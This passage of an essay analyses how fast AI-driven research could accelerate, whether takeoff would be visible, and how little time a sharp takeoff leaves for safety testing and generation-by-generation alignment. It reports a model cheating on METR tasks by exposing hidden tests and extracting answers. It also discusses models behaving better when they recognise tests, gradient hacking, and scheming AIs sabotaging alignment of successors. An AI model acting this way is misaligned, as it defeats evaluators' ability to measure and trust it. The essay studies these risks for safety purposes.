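The three estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a 90% interval entirely above the threshold, from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09, with a central value of 1.26, and the interval for the remaining field runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.2 for computer vision, the second with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

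These numbers rely heavily on indirect measurements. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in a field. If ideas came from neighbouring fields where the number of researchers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r would be too high or too low. The studies also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run.

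The worst problem is probably that the number of chips also grew during those years. Some of the apparent progress in software may have been possible only because researchers had more computing power each year. The transformer, for instance, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it doesn't. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips would stay about the same, so Chan and colleagues expect this bias to make the historical estimates of r too high.

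Other omissions would make the estimates too low. Most studies look only at the first stage of training, leaving out later training and better tools. Counting researchers also misses how much a very good one can do. Tadepalli notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could always outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If in reality no number of students could, an AI that gets smarter adds more to research than the standard model allows.

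Slow progress can itself be a sign of low r, which is a further difficulty for the late scenario. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If companies tripled their research effort every year for a decade and their software barely improved, the measured r would be close to zero, and automating that research would mostly produce more work with little benefit. So if AI stalls because the ideas have run out, automating research can't restart progress without a new paradigm that brings a fresh supply of easy ideas. But if AI stalls because it lacks one ability while its software keeps getting more efficient, r could stay high throughout the slow years, and the loop could start once AI gained that ability.

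### Improvement comes in rounds

An improved AI contributes nothing until somebody has built it and put it to work. The equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, as though every advance immediately made the researchers better. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the *generation time*. It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software scaffold it works inside, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips.

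In most cases, progress does not run to infinity once we account for the time each round of improvement takes. If every round takes three months, there are four rounds a year, and each makes a finite improvement. Progress can then be far faster than exponential, but it is still finite at every date. It can approach a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite level, only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

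Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends much more on how quickly the rounds get shorter than on how much each one achieves. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and Ord proves that growth stays finite even if the improvements get astronomically larger every time. If each round is half as long as the one before, their total length is finite, like that of the doublings described earlier that all fit into two years. Ord proves that growth then becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small amount.

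Generation time also affects progress at finite speeds, which are all that people working on this seriously expect. In the example above, the ninth doubling takes 15 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. As a crude test, suppose improved AI could join the research only once every three months, with λ, β and the starting pace unchanged. Progress would then take more than three years to reach ten times its starting pace, instead of 17 months.

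Real developers wouldn't have to wait that long for every improvement, because they can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the training itself. But Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far this can go. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulated search for useful discoveries to illustrate how slow tests limit progress. A searcher that always tested the best available idea finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and in about 900 when each took a hundred. AI research suits a fast loop better than chemistry does because it is mostly digital and many of its tests are short, but its biggest tests are long.

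Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, provided each round still improves AI by the same factor. Finally, progress slows as AI approaches some ceiling. The ceiling could come from the type of chip, the paradigm or the training data, and it could be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

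A series of ever-shorter rounds of AI research can fit years of progress into months, even if the pace never heads toward infinity. If rounds stopped getting shorter once they took a week, and each one doubled software quality, AI would make as much progress in less than three weeks as it now makes in a year.

Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, instead of the ratio λ/β, so values of r can't be compared directly across these papers. Both quantities are above 1 when λ is greater than β. In Chan and colleagues' example they are almost identical, at about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and the exponent 1.3.

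### What could slow the loop

Automated researchers would have to share chips with experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and 10% into final training runs.

How much this matters depends on how large the experiments have to be. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. If small experiments are enough, labour can replace computing power fairly well. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion can't happen.

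More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves. Suppose a developer trusts a result only after a test one hundredth as powerful as its biggest training run, and has enough compute for a hundred such tests a year. If a new algorithm makes all training ten times as efficient, the biggest run becomes ten times as powerful. A test one hundredth as powerful then takes as much compute as before, so the developer can still run only a hundred a year. But researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI might find better ways to do it.

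Some algorithms may also be useful only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until AI reaches a limit set by the available computing power. A late takeoff might be less constrained by this. If developers had kept buying chips through the years of slow progress, they would have enough computing power to benefit from algorithms that would have been useless earlier.

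The last tasks that only people can do limit the speed-up under Amdahl's law, but Tom Davidson and colleagues show in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026) that growth can still explode in principle if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. This is only a theoretical possibility, because nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

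Tadepalli gets a similar result for software alone. In this model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, but that share keeps shrinking. Progress depends on both *capability*, the share of tasks AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck, while if only capability improves, developers spread the same chips over more tasks without gaining any researchers. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

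To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures for each leading model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli calculates from people's completion times on 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both must be above 1. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

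Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a 49% probability, because the result depends on the ranges chosen. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. None of the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

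I'm especially wary of the high figure for capability because METR's tasks are software and research tasks with measurable outcomes. If AI stalls because it can't do something these tasks don't test, such as learning an unfamiliar subject on the job, the time horizon could keep doubling while people still did the important part of the research. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

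The limit from data varies more by field. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may not be able to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, since a computer can check whether an answer is right. Much of AI research can be checked in the same way, because an AI can change a training program and see whether it runs faster, whereas in biology it might have to wait for laboratory experiments.

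The loop may therefore speed up some kinds of progress much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a spurt that soon runs out. For example, if software uses chips at 50% of their capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. They also consider an acceleration confined to narrow skills, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing algorithms but hardly better at most of what the economy needs. Such an AI might still find an algorithm that learns from far less data, and progress could then quickly broaden.

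### How strong the loop is now

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also says that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. It calculated the second figure by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

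OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues say that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They base this partly on OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own research.

None of these figures measures acceleration. AI could write 80% of the code and save little time if that code was the easy part or if people spent the saved time checking it. The share of computing power that goes to AI coding shows only how much a company uses AI for that work, though the company presumably wouldn't increase it a hundredfold without getting some benefit. The figures also come from companies with an interest in appearing to lead, except for the task lengths, which also draw on tests by METR and other outsiders.

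There is some more direct evidence that AI can do research. An automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. Other AI systems found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a project. It reported that its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its models from 2025.

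El Louadi (2025) makes the sceptical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed an AI system improving itself in a sustained, open-ended way. Experiments have produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and humans devised all the major design advances between 2023 and 2025. Progress has also needed rapidly growing amounts of money and computing power, whereas a self-improving system should need less outside help over time.

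This preprint's evidence stops in November 2025, before most of the developments just described, and some of it was weak. One chart shows a smooth trend with no sign of self-improvement, but El Louadi calculated the trend from the growth of computing power and an established formula, so it would have been smooth whatever AI was contributing. Another compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, an exam-style test, but those gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100%. The preprint's point about growing inputs is stronger, because chips, staff and spending also grew quickly in 2026. A company that gets faster while hiring and buying at that rate hasn't shown that its AI could sustain the acceleration alone.

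Cunningham and colleagues try to separate the two. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and ask how much each extra point has to raise research productivity. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. In past data, doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep up the pace without outside help, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity again, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

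The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

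Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and research needs more than labour. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times, when all stages of training are counted. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate from Anthropic's survey. But given OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding, research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the evidence that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining,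 but a fairly small error could reverse that conclusion.

Each added point of model capability also helps research more than it used to. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The increase may not be smooth, because one new model could supply a single missing ability and take the feedback loop past the threshold.

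## Why the change might come without clear warning

If one new model could take the feedback loop past its threshold, the record of earlier models may not be enough to predict it. AI tests tend to stop working as AI improves, and companies use their most relevant systems internally before anyone else sees them. After years of disappointment, few people might listen to warnings anyway.

### What past growth can't settle

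Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a finite period, unless they make strong assumptions about the form the growth takes. By an explosion he means growth that would reach infinity by some fixed date. Suppose AI of quality A improves at a rate f(A). Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so getting from the present level A₀ to a higher level A₁ takes

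∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A₁

Growth explodes if this total stays below some fixed limit no matter how high A₁ is. Researchers can measure f only at levels AI has already reached, and AI got through those in a finite time whether or not growth will explode. Whether it does therefore depends on f at higher levels, which nobody has observed.

In a made-up example, A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of f(A) = A^0.8 per year until it reaches 100. This takes about seven and a half years, during which the growth rate falls from 100% a year to about 40%, and anyone who fits a curve to the data will conclude that progress is fading. Then AI gains some new ability, after which f(A) is proportional to A^1.5. The pace doesn't jump at that moment, but the curve goes vertical about five years later.

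It is just as easy to mistake accelerating growth for growth that will reach infinity. Ord points out that if some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure stays finite at every date. It would still grow about 300-fold in the first year, so the difference hardly matters for safety.

No finite set of data proves a law, but astronomers can still predict eclipses because they have good independent reasons to trust their equations. Nobody has such reasons to trust any particular f. Ord counts rising returns as limited evidence for an explosion, and he would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall.

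Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual measure of their strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. For AI in general, researchers don't even agree on what to measure, so they could look at the same systems for years and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

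### Tests that stop working

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation reports that the best leading model scored 0.50% at the release and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup. With features OpenAI designed to help it keep track of its work, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% the same day. Within six months, the test went from being too hard to show more than AI's weakness at it to being almost too easy to measure further progress.

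Scores can jump like this without a comparable jump in ability. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 0.5% of such puzzles, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve about 60%. The foundation scores ARC-AGI-3 differently, but scores on any test that requires long chains of correct moves will tend to stay near zero for a while and then rise sharply.

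A trend on one test is also little help in predicting progress on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) notes that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 could perhaps have guessed the scores for 2015, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. By 2018 language models were beating people at a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

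METR designed its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, partly to get around this. It puts short and long tasks on one scale, so a single line can cover many years of progress. But it also needs tasks that the best models fail. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the leading model two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's longest tasks took people about 16 hours, and it warned against using them to estimate anything longer. So for part of 2026, the best-known chart of AI progress couldn't have shown a sudden speed-up.

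METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press account of the results, which says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, but that no model matched people on work requiring judgment. This second-hand account suggests that the trend continued beyond what the old test could measure.

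Longer tasks don't help if a model cheats. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

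The time horizon could also give a false alarm. Ord compares it to the average time between a machine's failures, which goes to infinity as the machine becomes perfectly reliable. If an AI's chance of a mistake in each hour falls from 10% to 0.1%, the average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 1,000, while its success rate on one-hour jobs rises only from 90% to 99.9%. An AI could have an infinite time horizon on METR's kind of task and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar subject.

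Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), notes other ways the tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer has to be able to score them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the tasks with records OpenAI and Google have published of their internal work. In those records, AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure depends on Naam's own allowance for unclear instructions and broken tools, but no plausible allowance would close a gap of that size. People who expect a takeoff soon and people who don't can therefore both cite credible data.

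### Companies see it first

A feedback loop depends most on the AI systems that do AI research. Chan and colleagues note that developers use these systems internally before releasing them. Research could therefore become largely automated without outsiders knowing.

Something a bit like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to employees, internal data and unreleased models' results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*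 reports that three of the models finished training between July and October and were still unreleased.

Including those three newer models raised the estimate from Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 times to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says you could still argue from the public models alone that progress stepped up once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The result apparently surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

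The figure is open to doubt because the benchmarks behind it favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but more spending on staff and experiments could have been. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

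Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. Ordinary outside testing like this may be enough to say something about one model, but it can't show what thousands of copies do in a company's own systems over several months.

### When disappointment discredits warnings

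AI research has been through two long slumps, known as AI winters. In the 1970s the American and British governments cut funding when early promises failed. The British cuts followed a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, but dried up at the end of the decade after these proved brittle and expensive to maintain. For years afterwards many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The winters show how thoroughly interest can collapse, but the recovery took decades, so they aren't examples of a sudden leap that caught people unprepared.

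A much milder episode followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when disappointment with the model led to talk of a slowdown. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 for the previous leader. The length of task completed 80% of the time rose from 20 minutes to 25. One commenter called this strong evidence against the fast curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, in which the 80% figure reached four hours by the end of the year. Another pointed out that AI was scoring 75% on a coding test, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of August.

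The commenter who looked at the curve doubted that any model would get near four hours in 2025, and apparently none did. But in the version of METR's chart that Naam uses, Claude Mythos Preview reaches four hours in early 2026. The forecast that GPT-5 had seemed to refute was off by only a few months, at least on this measure. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, and GPT-5 does somewhat better on the new ones. The faster progress that METR later measured at Anthropic dates from October 2025, two months after the disappointment over GPT-5.

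That episode shows that people can judge the whole trend by one unimpressive release, and that their judgment can quickly become outdated. It was too short to show what a ten-year stall would do. Companies kept spending heavily on AI, and safety researchers didn't give up.

People who worry that AI will take us by surprise often point to earlier technologies that arrived soon after someone dismissed them. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recalls that Wilbur Wright predicted powered flight would take a thousand years, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In a 1908 speech, Wright remembered having said fifty. In October 1903 the New York Times guessed one million to ten million years, and the Wrights flew about two months later. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms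 as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so of reading about Rutherford's dismissal.

These stories prove only that experts can be wrong shortly before a breakthrough. People retell them because the pessimists were wrong, and rarely tell stories about the many pessimists who were right. Overly optimistic predictions are easy to find too. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. To learn how often experts miss a breakthrough, you would have to collect their predictions beforehand and count those that proved too optimistic as well as those that proved too pessimistic.

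### How forecasters have done

Forecasting platforms and tournaments collect predictions beforehand. If Anyone Builds It gives the record of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In 2021 its users expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. A good forecast should change with the news, but it shouldn't keep moving in the same direction, because forecasters who could see that pattern would already have adjusted. The expected date moved 16 years earlier in two years, which suggests that the first estimate was poor.

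The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system then barely changed for three years. It was 2033 in 2023 and October 2032 in July 2026, even though AI improved enormously in between. The forecasters may have expected those improvements. They may also have decided that the remaining abilities were harder than they had thought, and a belief like that could persist through a stall in progress and then turn out to be wrong.

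Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. On Naam's figures, *AI 2027* overestimated the length of the research tasks that AI can do in real companies more than a hundredfold.

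### The trend that has held

The best evidence that people could track the change is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and so is less affected when one of them stops being useful. Epoch AI says the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024. At 14 points a year from there, the score would have been 152 when GPT-5 appeared and 167 when GPT-6 Astra did. Their actual scores were 150 and 167. The 14-point rate comes from much of the same data, so this isn't a successful prediction, but it shows how steady progress was while the mood swung from excitement to disappointment and back.

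Part of the steadiness comes from the index's scale. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index equal a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. A gain of fourteen points a year would then multiply the task length by about seven every year. A straight line on the index is therefore compatible with very fast change, as steady Elo gains are in chess.

The index also might not show an acceleration in time. Epoch found that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but its analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months later. METR's report on Anthropic appeared 13 months after the speed-up it describes, and it relied on data outsiders don't have. New models arrive every few weeks or months and their scores are noisy, so a change of pace takes time to detect. The index can track a gradual takeoff, but one that lasted six months could be over before the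 trend had clearly changed. If the takeoff began when somebody supplied a missing ability that none of the tests measures, the index would give no warning.

### What to watch instead

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators that look directly at how AI companies do research. Ten of them could help to detect the start of an intelligence explosion:

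| Indicator | Possible sign of an acceleration | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | AI can do more of the work | Long, messy projects; most tests cover only software, and they saturate |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | People add less and less | Changes between trials, which are slow, expensive and hard to compare |
| Compute needed for a given result | The same result takes much less compute | Whether the best possible result is improving, and whether AI caused the gain |
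| Staff surveys | Researchers report large time savings | Overestimates, and work that people no longer think of as theirs |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations unchanged | Bad decisions, and involvement that staff play down |
| How researchers spend their time | They supervise AI instead of doing research | Mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
| Number of researchers | A company needs fewer | Automation that makes the remaining people more valuable, so that hiring continues |
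| Where compute goes | More goes to AI working inside the company | Growth in AI work that efficiency gains make cheaper |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | The cause, which could be chip prices, larger training runs or waste |
| What AI may do without approval | It may start large training runs | Actual practice, if people ignore the rules or approve everything |

The other four concern oversight: whether a company's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misalignment, how many defects AI-made work contains, and how often AI systems actually try to subvert research. These could show that a company is losing control of its research even if progress isn't accelerating. But they would miss problems that an AI hides, and models increasingly recognize tests.

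Two of these measures can differ widely, as they did at Anthropic. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company was progressing about twice as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain isn't the same as a whole company's.

Ord would add generation time to the list, and suggests requiring leading developers to report it. METR has proposed another measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave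 six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. A rapid rise in the horizon would be a useful warning, because the measure includes the cost of experiments as well as labour. But the contest has one fixed goal and an exact score, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

Most of the 14 indicators describe automation that has already happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The companies would also collect most of the data, and might understate the figures for fear that governments would intervene. Comparing several indicators would help with some of these problems, but not when a single human task is slowing all the research. Under Amdahl's law, automating the last 1% of the work can speed up research enormously, but a chart of AI's share of the work would only rise from 99% to 100%.

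## How much time a sharp takeoff leaves for safety work

A clear warning that takeoff has begun is useful only if there is still time to act on it. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress speeds up tenfold in about 17 months. Having less time might not matter if safety research sped up just as much. Some parts of that research could, but others depend on things that AI can't easily accelerate.

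### What limits the speed of safety work

Some tests need calendar time. Certain failures appear only after an AI has worked on a job for several days, and others only after a large model has finished training, which can take three months or more. With more chips, researchers could run many of these tests at once, but each would take as long as before.

Other research has to be done one step at a time. Suppose a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test. Researchers have to notice this, find out how the model recognizes the test, build one it doesn't recognize, and then see how it behaves. As in other AI research, adding people or copies of an AI can't shorten this sequence much.

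Safety researchers also learn from what goes wrong in systems people already use. Someone has to spot a failure, trace its cause and check that the fix works on the next model, so each lesson takes at least one generation of AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example from physics of how long scientists can take to correct a mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Their error did little harm during those 18 years, but a mistaken belief that an AI is safe could do a great deal of harm before anyone corrected it.

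Finally, people have to read the results and decide whether to believe them. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and METR's wider study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Both periods include time spent running tests, but they give an idea of how long careful outsiders take now.

All of this slows ordinary AI research too. If every useful experiment took three months, a sharp takeoff would not happen. But a developer can often tell within hours whether a new algorithm trains a small model faster, even if nobody understands why it works. Showing that a model is safe usually takes longer and involves more judgment.

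### How far AI could advance during one test

Suppose software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example. By the end of a test that lasts t months, new systems are 2^(t/4.5) times better than the ones tested. If progress is p times as fast, they are 2^(pt/4.5) times better.

| Length of the test | Gap at the current pace | Gap at three times the pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
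|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Two months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| Six months | 2.5 times | 16 times | about 10,000 times |

"Better" here means that developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. In the past data that Cunningham and colleagues used, each doubling added about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap after a two-month test would therefore grow from about 2 points at the current pace to about 20 at ten times the pace. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months apart, differ by 17 points, so a 20-point gap would be like finishing a safety report on GPT-5 when the company was already using something better than GPT-6 Astra.

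The example assumes that the developer keeps improving its AI during the test and uses every improvement immediately. Long training runs could delay that and make the real gap smaller. The example also assumes that the pace stays at ten times throughout the two months, but in Chan and colleagues' model it would keep rising. Starting from ten times the original pace, their formula reaches infinity in about 1.9 months, before the test ends. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but the result could still be worse than 22.

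A system that is 22 times better is not necessarily 22 times as dangerous, and the test results might still apply to it. But even an improvement of 1.4 times could include the one new ability that makes those results worthless.

To keep the gap at 1.4 times when progress is ten times as fast, testers would have to finish in six days, or the developer would have to wait for them. If the developer paused for two months of testing after every doubling, the first doubling would take 6.5 months instead of 4.5. The ninth would take about 75 days instead of 15, which is five times as long. Waiting would therefore slow progress most when the systems are most powerful, and a developer with competitors may shorten the test instead.

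### Using each generation to align the next

AI companies hope to keep up by having each generation of AI help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6.

Bowkis and colleagues set out such a plan in steps. Researchers begin with an AI, Agent 0, that they have good reason to believe isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own aim. They work with Agent 0 to align the somewhat more capable Agent 1 and to estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 joins the research and helps to do the same for Agent 2. Because people hand over more of the work each time, the estimate also has to cover whether they will be able to check Agent 1's research.

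The case for this plan is that people only need an AI that is good at alignment research, which may be much easier to build safely than a superintelligence. Judging such research may also be easier than doing it. If today's models can help without being dangerous, perhaps they can help build slightly better assistants that aren't dangerous either.

It is important that each AI generation be only slightly better than the one that helped to align it. At ten times the current pace, software quality doubles about every two weeks. If each generation is twice as good as the last, people and AI together have two weeks to do the research, estimate the risk and decide what to do. If they need two months, each generation will be about 22 times better than the last.

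If the step from one AI to the next is large, the older AI may be unable to follow what the newer one is doing, and the newer one may fail in new ways that nobody has practised on. Bowkis and colleagues mention *gradient hacking*, in which an AI deliberately influences its own training. If earlier studies all assumed that AI couldn't do this, the first generation that could would invalidate them all at once.

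Small steps also mean more handovers, and so more chances for one to go wrong. To use made-up numbers, if each of nine handovers had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all nine were sound would be only 63%. One bad handover could ruin the later ones, since a scheming AI could sabotage the research meant to align its successors. It would be less bad if an agent and its human colleagues failed to find a way to align the next one, because they would know they had failed and could stop, unless competition prevented it.

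### AI that does safety research

The strongest counterargument is that AI will also speed up safety research. Two experiments in 2026 support this.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A small language model labeled examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learned from those labels. The agents had to get the larger model to learn the task without copying the mistakes. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

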